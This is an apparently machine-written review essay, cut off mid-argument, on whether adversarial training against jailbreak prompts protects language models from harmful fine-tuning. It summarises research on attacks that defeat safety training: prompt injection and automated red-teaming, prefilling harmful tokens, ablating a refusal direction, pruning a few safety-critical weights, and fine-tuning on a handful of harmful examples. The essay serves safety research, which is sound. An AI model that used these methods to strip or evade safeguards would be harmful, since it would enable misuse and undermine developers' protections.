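# Does adversarial safety training on prompts protect a model against changes to its weights?

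## Changing a model through its prompts and through its weights

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation, which depends on the input and the model's weights. The input is the user's question, plus any instructions, documents or web pages that arrive with it. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training. The model's behaviour is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the weights. Prompt space is the set of all possible inputs x, and weight space is the set of all possible values of θ.

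Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons. People have found ways around this training by changing either the prompt (x) or the weights (θ). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a refusing model to comply, and it leaves θ unchanged. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, changes θ, so the model may respond differently to every later input. Harmful fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests or regain an ability that its developer had suppressed. Afterward, the attacker can often ask a plain question instead of writing a clever prompt.

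Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that most safety testing is done through prompts. Much of the hardening that follows from this testing is also done through prompts, and it is far from obvious that it gives a model any protection against changes to its weights.

### The red-teaming loop

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or changes that make a model misbehave. When red-teaming with prompts, an attacker typically writes a prompt meant to draw out bad behaviour, reads the response, and revises the prompt towards whatever came closer to working. Increasingly, the attacker is another AI system. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes one that discards failed attacks and builds on successful ones. GPT-Red looks for prompt injections,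 which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads on a user's behalf.

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model to behave well on the attacks that worked, then has the red team attack the new version. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI credits this process with making GPT-5.6 "much more robust to prompt injections". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) had already described using automated red-teaming to find and patch exploits against the company's browser agent before anyone used them.

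Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard mathematical form, working with image classifiers. Let L measure how far the model's output is from the desired output y, and let S be the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. Training then looks for

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

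The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change δ that does the most damage, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even that damage small. In their experiments, S allowed each pixel to shift by a small fixed amount. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no allowed attack can fool the network. This guarantee is hard to achieve. The inner maximum has to be approximated by a gradient search, and their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

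The guarantee does not extend beyond S. S is also much vaguer for language models, because there is no natural distance between two pieces of text. In practice, it becomes the collection of prompts that the red team happened to find. In this game, the developer changes θ through adversarial training, but the attacker cannot change the weights.

### Taking the worst case over weights

Give the attacker the weights instead, and the objective becomes

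min over θ of [ max over δ in S of the average, over examples (x, y), of L(f(x; θ + δ), y) ]

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives this formulation from the classical one by replacing the input perturbation with a parameter perturbation. Here δ is the change in the weights produced by a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning.

In the weight version, the maximum is outside the average, so a single δ acts on all the examples at once, whereas in the prompt version each example gets its own worst δ. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which trains image classifiers against both kinds of change together, calls the per-example worst case "local" and the shared one "global". An attacker may need to rework a jailbreak for each new request, while one successful weight change can unlock a whole class of requests.

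The size of the weight change also matters. The 2020 paper limits the change to a fixed fraction of the size of each layer's weights. Someone with a copy of the model can change the weights by any amount, so the 2026 paper drops this limit and simulates long fine-tuning runs.

Between prompts and weights are activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on its way from x to an output. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) split the network in two and add δ to the activations passed from the first part to the second, leaving x and θ unchanged. Such perturbations can produce activation patterns that no real input produces. Some are also equivalent to weight changes, because adding the same vector at one layer for every input has the same effect as editing that layer's bias terms, which are part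 of θ. Circuit breakers, a defence against harmful requests, also act on activations, by scrambling them.

### Who can change what

Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in θ, which takes a lot of hardware for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs less. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns an addition to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W₀ but a much lower rank, and together they hold far fewer numbers than W₀. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that stored the change took up 35 megabytes. After training, BA can be added to W₀, which leaves an ordinary model of the original shape.

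Ordinary users of a chatbot can change only the input x. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also change the weights θ, but only by submitting examples to a provider that can filter them and inspect the result. Anyone who downloads open weights or obtains leaked ones can change inputs, activations and weights with nobody watching. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that a provider can add defences during or after a customer's fine-tuning, whereas an open model has only the protection that its developer built in before release. Even so, Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open models, did not include attacks on the weights.

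The developer also belongs on this list, because it usually keeps training a model after the safety work. That training can go wrong without an attacker. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models only on examples of good behaviour, then tested them in contexts where the same behaviour is inappropriate. In the tests on gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Checking the training examples one by one would not have revealed a problem. Weight changes are therefore a concern even for a company that keeps its weights private.

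### Three claims and a rival explanation

The suspicion that prompt training leaves the weights exposed bundles together three claims, and each needs its own kind of test:

- **Adversarial training on prompts protects only against inputs like those used in training.** The test is to attack the model with kinds of prompt that the training left out.
- **It gives little protection against changes to the weights.** Here one takes a model with the training and a matching model without it, fine-tunes both in the same way, and compares how much harmful behaviour comes back.
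- **Training against simulated weight changes closes the gap.** This calls for other people, using other fine-tuning methods and bigger budgets, to try to break the result.

These can come apart. A model might cope very well with unfamiliar jailbreaks and still give way after a little fine-tuning.

If a model trained on adversarial prompts resists such prompts but fails after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may just be a stronger intervention than the prompts were. In that case, a strong enough prompt would also have made the model fail, and it would matter little whether the change came through the prompt or the weights. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the training protects against prompts but not against weight changes.

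Fine-tuning works better than prompting on ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-3 does reasonably well from a few examples in its prompt and significantly better after fine-tuning. The pattern holds for attacks too. Che and colleagues tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of one Llama model that had been trained to lose it, 64 of their own and one released by another team. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on all but one version, and the attacks on weights and activations needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks. When prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute were added, fine-tuning still matched or beat the best prompt attack on 60 of the 65.

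The strength of the attack also matters within fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weakened attack. One of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested.

Some evidence suggests that different ways of changing a model's behaviour act on the same internal state. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models examples in a prompt and direct changes to activations as two ways of shifting one "belief state". As the number of examples grows, the model's behaviour changes slowly and then quickly, along an S-shaped curve, and steering the activations moves that curve. The paper covers models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and doesn't study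 fine-tuning, so extending its findings to weight changes is a guess, though a natural one.

An experiment to tell the two explanations apart needs an undefended copy of the model and attacks of matched strength, such as a prompt attack and a fine-tuning attack that do equal harm to that copy. If prompt training then blocks the prompt attack but barely slows the fine-tuning, strength can't be the whole explanation. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though perhaps less for deciding whether to release weights, since attackers will use the stronger attack either way. More and harder prompt training might eventually help against fine-tuning if the attacks differ only in strength, but not if they change the model by different routes.

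### Scoring harm

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under an attack. This rate depends heavily on what counts as fulfilling a request. Many studies have counted any answer that isn't a refusal, which can greatly overstate harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They also found that a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human raters.

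Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, has a language model grade each answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. On average, these scores were within about 0.01 of the human ratings.

The same paper found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. The prompts that best overcame refusals in other models also lowered the quality of answers from Dolphin, which had no safety training and did not refuse requests. Counting non-refusals therefore overstates what prompt attacks achieve, which can make them look closer to fine-tuning than they are. Attackers also do better when they can try many jailbreaks on each request. The best single jailbreak scored 0.74 against GPT-4o, while picking the best of 37 for each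 request scored 0.95.

StrongREJECT tests whether a model is both willing and able to help. WMDP-Bio tests only knowledge, using four-choice questions on hazardous biology, so guessing gets 25%. It is the biology part of a larger benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 questions across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the dangerous material, so the test is a proxy. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, since it may be unable to put the facts together into a working plan.

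These scores mean little without a check on general ability, because a damaged model can look safe. In tests by Che and colleagues, a defence called TAR held WMDP-Bio accuracy to 36% under the best attack on the model's weights or activations, while every other method allowed at least 57%. But the model with TAR could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 out of 1 for conversational ability, against 0.78 for the original model.

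A damaged model can also be mistaken for a harmful one. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only for the highest possible StrongREJECT score, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. A grader rates such a model's answers as harmful, but it is doubtful that they would be much use to anyone. For their main results, they therefore count only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples, has the same problem. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for emergent misalignment that tracks capability, coherence and refusal as well as misbehaviour.

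## What theory says about protection carrying over from prompts to weights

Adversarial training on prompts is meant to make the loss small for every allowed input at one setting of the weights, θ. Fine-tuning changes the weights to θ + δ, so the model computes a different function. A bound on the first function's loss does not imply a bound on the second's without some further condition relating the two functions.

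Two models can respond identically to every input and still differ in how large a weight change it takes to break them. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by b and then by a, and refuses when the result is above 0. It computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01. To make the network stop refusing the input 1, an attacker has to move the weights by 1 in the first version but by only 0.01 in the second. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) makes this point more generally for deep linear networks. In those networks, sharpness (how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum) depends on how the network implements a function, not on which function it is.

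### A model with two weights

Suppose a model refuses a request x whenever the score w·x is above 0, where w holds the model's two weights. Harmful requests have the form x = (1, u), where the 1 marks the request as harmful and u represents the wording the attacker can choose. With w = (1, 0.5), the plain request (1, 0) scores 1, so the model refuses. An attacker who picks u = −3 lowers the score to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model complies.

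Adversarial training removes this weakness by driving the second weight to zero. With w = (1, 0), every harmful request scores 1 whatever u is, so the model refuses them all, which is the best any prompt defence could do.

An attacker who can change the weights must lower the first weight from 1 to 0 to stop the model refusing the plain request (1, 0), a change of length 1. The original model needs the same change, because the plain request multiplies its second weight by 0. Training that blocked every jailbreak therefore hasn't increased the weight change this attack requires.

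An attacker who changes both the prompt and the weights can succeed with a smaller weight change. The shortest weight change that brings a refused request's score to zero has length (w·x)/‖x‖. For the hardened model and u = −3, this length is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the change moves w from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.3). The original model complies with that request without any weight change, so the training helped here. But the protection is fragile if u has no limit, because any positive second weight, however small, lets through a request with a sufficiently negative u.

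Deep networks can be fragile in a similar way. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) proved in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* that if a trained classifier is deep enough and meets certain conditions, some small change to its parameters leaves its accuracy on ordinary inputs intact but lowers its robustness to altered inputs below any chosen bound. They also computed such changes for two standard image classifiers. The theorem doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning would produce such a change.

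### Prompts as weight changes

The case for some carry-over starts with a line of algebra. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing the input by d gives W(x + d). Leaving the input alone and adding the matrix W d xᵀ/‖x‖² to W gives

(W + W d xᵀ/‖x‖²) x = Wx + W d = W(x + d),

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². The later layers receive identical numbers either way. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, the lowest rank that a LoRA update can have. A model that behaves well when its input changes by d must therefore also behave well, on that input, under the matching weight change.

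In the two-weight model, the jailbreak changes the plain request (1, 0) by d = (0, −3). For the original weights, the matching weight change is (−1.5, 0), which gives w = (−0.5, 0.5), and the plain request now scores −0.5, the same as the jailbreak did. For the hardened weights, w·d is zero, so the matching weight change is also zero. A weight change of (−1, 0) breaks the hardened model, and it matches an input change of (−1, 0). A prompt attacker can't use that input change because it would erase what makes the request harmful, so adversarial training didn't need to cover it.

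Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, carried this algebra over to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In a transformer block, an attention layer mixes in information from the rest of the text, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a query token x (a token is a piece of text) without some context C, and A(C, x) its output with that context. Supplying the context then has the same effect on the block's output for x as leaving it out and adding

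ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. This is the earlier formula with attention outputs in place of raw inputs.

Many matrices would produce the same final output, and the formula gives the smallest one that reproduces the output of that first matrix multiplication. Real transformers also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, so they need a vector update as well as the matrix. The result holds for any prompt and any weights, as long as A(x) is non-zero. It holds even for the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't show by itself that reading a prompt resembles learning from it.

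Dherin and colleagues ran experiments on transformers trained to do linear regression. In a ten-layer model, outputs with the context matched outputs with the patched weights to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra. The implicit updates also reduced test error in much the same way as fine-tuning on the same examples, and the two pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds a rank-one update, but leaves models trained on language to future work.

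### What a prompt cannot reach

For a single request, changing a layer's matrix affects the model only through the vector it adds to the layer's output, and a suitable context might add much the same vector. But the weight update ΔW that reproduces a context's effect depends on the query token x, so Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed update can reproduce that effect exactly across many requests. In a one-layer model, they approximated the effect with a fixed update fitted to as many as 100 queries, and its error on new queries shrank as they fitted it to more queries.

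Fine-tuning produces one δ that acts on every input, whereas a jailbreak affects only the request that contains it. In the two-weight example, the original model scores the harmless request (−1, 0) at −1 and answers it. The edited weights (−0.5, 0.5) have exactly the same effect as the jailbreak on the plain harmful request, but they score this harmless request at 0.5, so the edited model refuses it.

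Fine-tuning can also change a model in far more ways than a prompt can. It can set all 16 million entries of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, along with the weights in every other layer. For a given query token, a context controls at most the 4,000 numbers in A(C, x) − A(x), and can give them only values that some actual text produces. Prompt attacks therefore cover a small fraction of the possible weight changes, and a model that resists all of them has not been tested against the rest.

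### Flat in the weights, smooth in the inputs

There is more theoretical support for protection carrying over from weights to inputs than from inputs to weights. The idea goes back to two training methods from 2020 that seek "flat" solutions, where small weight changes barely raise the loss.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduces SAM, a training method meant to improve accuracy on new data rather than resist attacks. SAM uses the worst-case objective over weights given earlier, but limits the length of δ to a small radius ρ. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The method is motivated by a theorem that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within ρ,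 plus a term that depends on the size of the weights. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* applied the same idea to adversarial training, which overfit badly. One network resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of new ones, and the gap widened as the loss became more sensitive to changes in the weights. Adding worst-case weight changes to the training raised the best robustness on new images from 52.79% to 55.39%, while random changes of similar size hardly helped. The useful worst-case changes were around 0.1% to 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights. At 2%, the loss was least sensitive to weight changes, but robustness fell. The training was meant to make networks resist altered images, so the gain is little evidence that a network would survive a determined attack on its weights.

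Later work mostly supports the link. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same correlation using measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that SAM makes image classifiers more resistant to input attacks even though it never trains on attacked images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports that SAM notably improves this resistance. For language models, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that a defence trained against simulated fine-tuning also helped against jailbreak prompts.

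Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, offer an explanation. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁. Let g be the sensitivity of the output f to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is g xᵀ and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg. Both contain g, which gives

‖gradient of f in x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f in W₁‖.

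If small weight changes can't move the output much, then small input changes can't either, as long as the first-layer weights W₁ aren't too large and the input x isn't too small. The link between sensitivity to weight changes and the flatness of the loss assumes squared loss and a network that fits its training data exactly. In experiments on two image classifiers, sensitivity to weight changes and sensitivity to input changes rose and fell together across many training runs.

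Rescaling the weights can change flatness without changing the function, as in the example with a and b. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) deals with this problem by treating all weight settings connected by such rescalings as a single point and measuring flatness among those points. A similar inequality then holds, with an extra constant, still under squared loss and an exact fit.

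### Why the converse does not follow

The inequality allows the input gradient W₁ᵀg to be small while g is large, because W₁ᵀ can shrink or cancel g. For example, in the two-weight model, the gradient of w·x with respect to x is w, and adversarial training cut the second entry of w from 0.5 to 0. The gradient with respect to w is x, which comes from the request, so training cannot reduce it.

Protection against input changes carries over to the first layer's weights to a limited extent. If the first layer's weight matrix W₁ is invertible and the model withstands every change to an input x up to length ε, it also withstands every change to W₁ up to length ε/(‖W₁⁻¹‖ ‖x‖), because some input change of length at most ε has the same effect. But this requires protection against input changes in every direction, which red-teaming a language model doesn't provide. The result also doesn't cover later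 layers, which would need similar protection against changes to their own inputs, the activations. Latent adversarial training aims to provide roughly that.

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training on inputs makes a network more sensitive to weight changes. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) proves, for a one-layer classifier much like the two-weight model, that the loss on attacked inputs becomes sharper in the weights as the attacks used in training grow. The proof covers a narrow case because it sets the gradient to zero at every data point separately, which is possible only if each attack is as large as the data point itself. The paper's experiments with ResNet18, a deeper image classifier, showed the same trend and are probably better evidence. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*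 (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) also found that training against large input changes leads to sharper minima.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained small four-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and then applied worst-case changes to inputs and weights. The network adversarially trained on inputs was less robust to weight changes than the one with standard training. A network hardened against weight changes was only slightly more robust to altered inputs than the standard one, which is in tension with the SAM results.

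Sharpening doesn't seem to be inevitable. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, the loss stayed flat until robustness on new images peaked, and sharpened only as training continued past that point. Several improved forms of adversarial training also ended up flatter than the basic one. These experiments show at most that adversarial training on inputs can leave a network no sturdier against weight changes, and sometimes less sturdy.

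### What the arguments cannot settle about large models

Gradients and sharpness describe the loss only near θ. An attacker with a copy of the weights can change them by any amount that leaves the model useful, and a loss that is flat near θ may rise steeply further out. Sharpness can also overstate the risk, since a model that looks sharp in its worst direction might be fairly robust in the directions that fine-tuning takes.

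Those directions are the main unknown. If a large model's refusals depend on a few internal features, and jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning both work by suppressing them, then hardening those features against prompts might also make harmful fine-tuning harder. If adversarial training instead adds a separate detector for strange-looking prompts, fine-tuning can remove the underlying refusals without changing the detector. The algebra is compatible with both possibilities, and it doesn't give a figure for how much any defence could slow an attacker's training. Researchers have to look at what safety training changes inside a real model to find out which possibility is closer to the truth.

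## Where safety training is stored in a model's weights

If safety training changes only a small part of a model, a small weight change could undo it. Researchers have looked for that part in the words a model produces, in its activations and in its weights, mostly using open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Finding it would help explain why refusal is fragile, but it wouldn't show whether adversarial training on prompts makes refusal less fragile, because most of these studies use finished models and don't vary the training.

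### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer to a request x is a product:

P(answer | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mostly works this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also compared how the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and their base models, which have had no safety training, predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

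Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues started the base Llama-2 model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when they started the chat model's answers with five tokens of a harmful reply, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

Harmful fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens most, and raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. To test whether the changes to those tokens were responsible, Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens. With the penalty, the attack success rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9% on Llama, and 1.9% instead of 81.6% on Gemma. Because the experiment intervened on the early tokens,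 it is good evidence that changes to them caused the attack to succeed. The penalty works as a defence only if the provider controls the fine-tuning.

Later work finds the same weakness in other models. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that five models opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. But training can make refusals less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples, which strengthened the suppression of harmful text at tokens 20 to 100 by a factor of 2.7, averaged over three models.

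A model that has failed to refuse may also still represent its answer as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn makes the distinction clearest.

### One refusal direction or several

A "direction" in a model's activations is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction whose removal largely stopped the model refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. A simple change to the weights has the same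 effect as removing the direction from the activations, and does little damage to the model's other abilities.

The paper also found that adversarial suffixes, which are jailbreak strings added to the end of a request, suppress this direction. Some prompt attacks and some weight changes therefore act on the same feature, and in those cases training on prompts might also protect against changes to the weights.

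Refusal doesn't depend only on this direction, however. With the changed weights, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. As Arditi and colleagues point out, someone who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out, but the Llama result suggests the model could also refuse in another way.

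Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests a shared core. However, removing directions left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work in which Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

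In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families, and showed that jailbreaks exploit it in different ways. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. An attack that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active, and one that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Training a model to resist different attacks might therefore strengthen different parts of the mechanism.

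Fine-tuning moves these directions too. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked three models through ordinary instruction training and found that the refusal direction turned steadily, with the largest shift early on. The paper's suggestion that this contributes to the loss of safety is speculative. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, harmful fine-tuning turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4°.

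*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two changes that could weaken refusal. Harmful requests may stop activating the refusal directions, or the directions themselves may change. Some evidence favours the first. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) restored the original refusal direction to the weights of a Llama-2 model after medical fine-tuning. The success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 31% to 4%, so the rest of the model could still respond to that direction. The restoration didn't help on every test, and on one the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.8%.

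### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat that matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. In a low-rank version of the experiment, removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) had a similar effect.

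Storing safety in so few weights may make a model easy to break by deletion, but fine-tuning can also break it without changing those weights. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples. With 100 examples, the attack success rate reached 89% when 67% of the weights were frozen, compared with 94% when none were. Freezing helped more with only 10 examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

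Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge the idea that safety is stored in a distinct part of the weights. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and identified the main directions in which safety training had moved each model's weights. Then they fine-tuned the models on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the weight change that lay along those directions. This reduced both harmfulness and accuracy on maths. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less.

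These results conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those needed for other tasks, cut accuracy from 58% to about 35%. A model uses many of the same weights to refuse a request and to understand it. Ponkshe and colleagues also found no distinct safety region in activations. This doesn't rule out the refusal direction, because they compared the patterns that account for most of the variation in activations, and a direction can control refusal while accounting for little of that variation.

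*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why avoiding the safety-relevant directions may not work for long. Fine-tuning on a harmless task may start out perpendicular to these directions, but the curvature of the task's loss can bend its path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training multiplies the damage by 16. A model that looks safe after a short test could therefore be weak evidence of how it would fare in a longer one.

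### Random weight changes and chosen ones

Safety training that is fragile under fine-tuning can still withstand random changes to the weights, up to a point. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) in random directions and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the models refused. Refusal stayed at its original level over a wide region, which they called the "safety basin", and then collapsed abruptly at the edge.

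Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples moved both models out of the basin, raising Llama-2's attack success rate from 0.2% to 85.2% and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%. The paper proposes a score called VISAGE, which averages a model's safety over random weight changes, as a measure of how well the model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna, 85 to 73, and held up slightly better. But after 100 examples their attack success rates were 95.4% and 96.7%, so Llama-2's larger basin gave it very little extra protection.

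Both findings can hold because the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. A small weight change δ changes the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. If δ has length ρ and points along g, the loss changes by about ρ‖g‖. If δ points in a random direction, the loss typically changes by only about ρ‖g‖/√d, where d is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so to a first approximation, a random change does tens of thousands of times less damage than a change of the same length along the gradient.

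In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of moving the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-8B in random directions and in the worst direction. For Qwen, they established with 99% confidence that small steps in over 90% of random directions left its safety score unchanged. Even a small step in the worst direction, which they found by gradient search, destroyed the model's safety and its other abilities.

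They also measured the weight changes from real fine-tuning on Qwen, rescaled to the same length as the random changes. Training on data similar to the original behaved much like a random change, while training on a general instruction dataset left a narrower safe region. Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly but general knowledge, maths and coding held up. This direction is more dangerous than the worst-case direction, because an attacker wants a model that still works.

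The two studies disagree on whether the basin is specific to safety. Peng and colleagues saw other abilities decline gradually, whereas the newer study, by Chen and colleagues, found basins for maths and coding too. Part of the flatness comes from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities of answers instead, the landscape became smooth, although they argue that scoring doesn't explain all of the flatness. A model may therefore be losing confidence in its refusals well before it stops refusing.

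*AsFT* (2025) found that the basin is also wider in some directions than in others. A model can move a long way along the line between its unaligned and aligned weights and stay safe, but only a short way in harmful directions. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that even if a defence widens the basin, an attacker can keep training until the model leaves it.

Jailbreaks are more sensitive to random weight changes than ordinary refusals are. Peng and colleagues found that slightly perturbing the weights made many published jailbreak prompts fail, though their Llama-2 test had only six prompts. A slight change to a model may therefore be enough to block a prompt optimised against its exact weights.

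### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation for fragility. They argue that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data. Let D₁ be the pretraining data and D₂ the much smaller alignment data. When a small third dataset is added, then, up to a constant factor,

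rate at which the fit to D₂ worsens ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate at which the fit to D₁ worsens.

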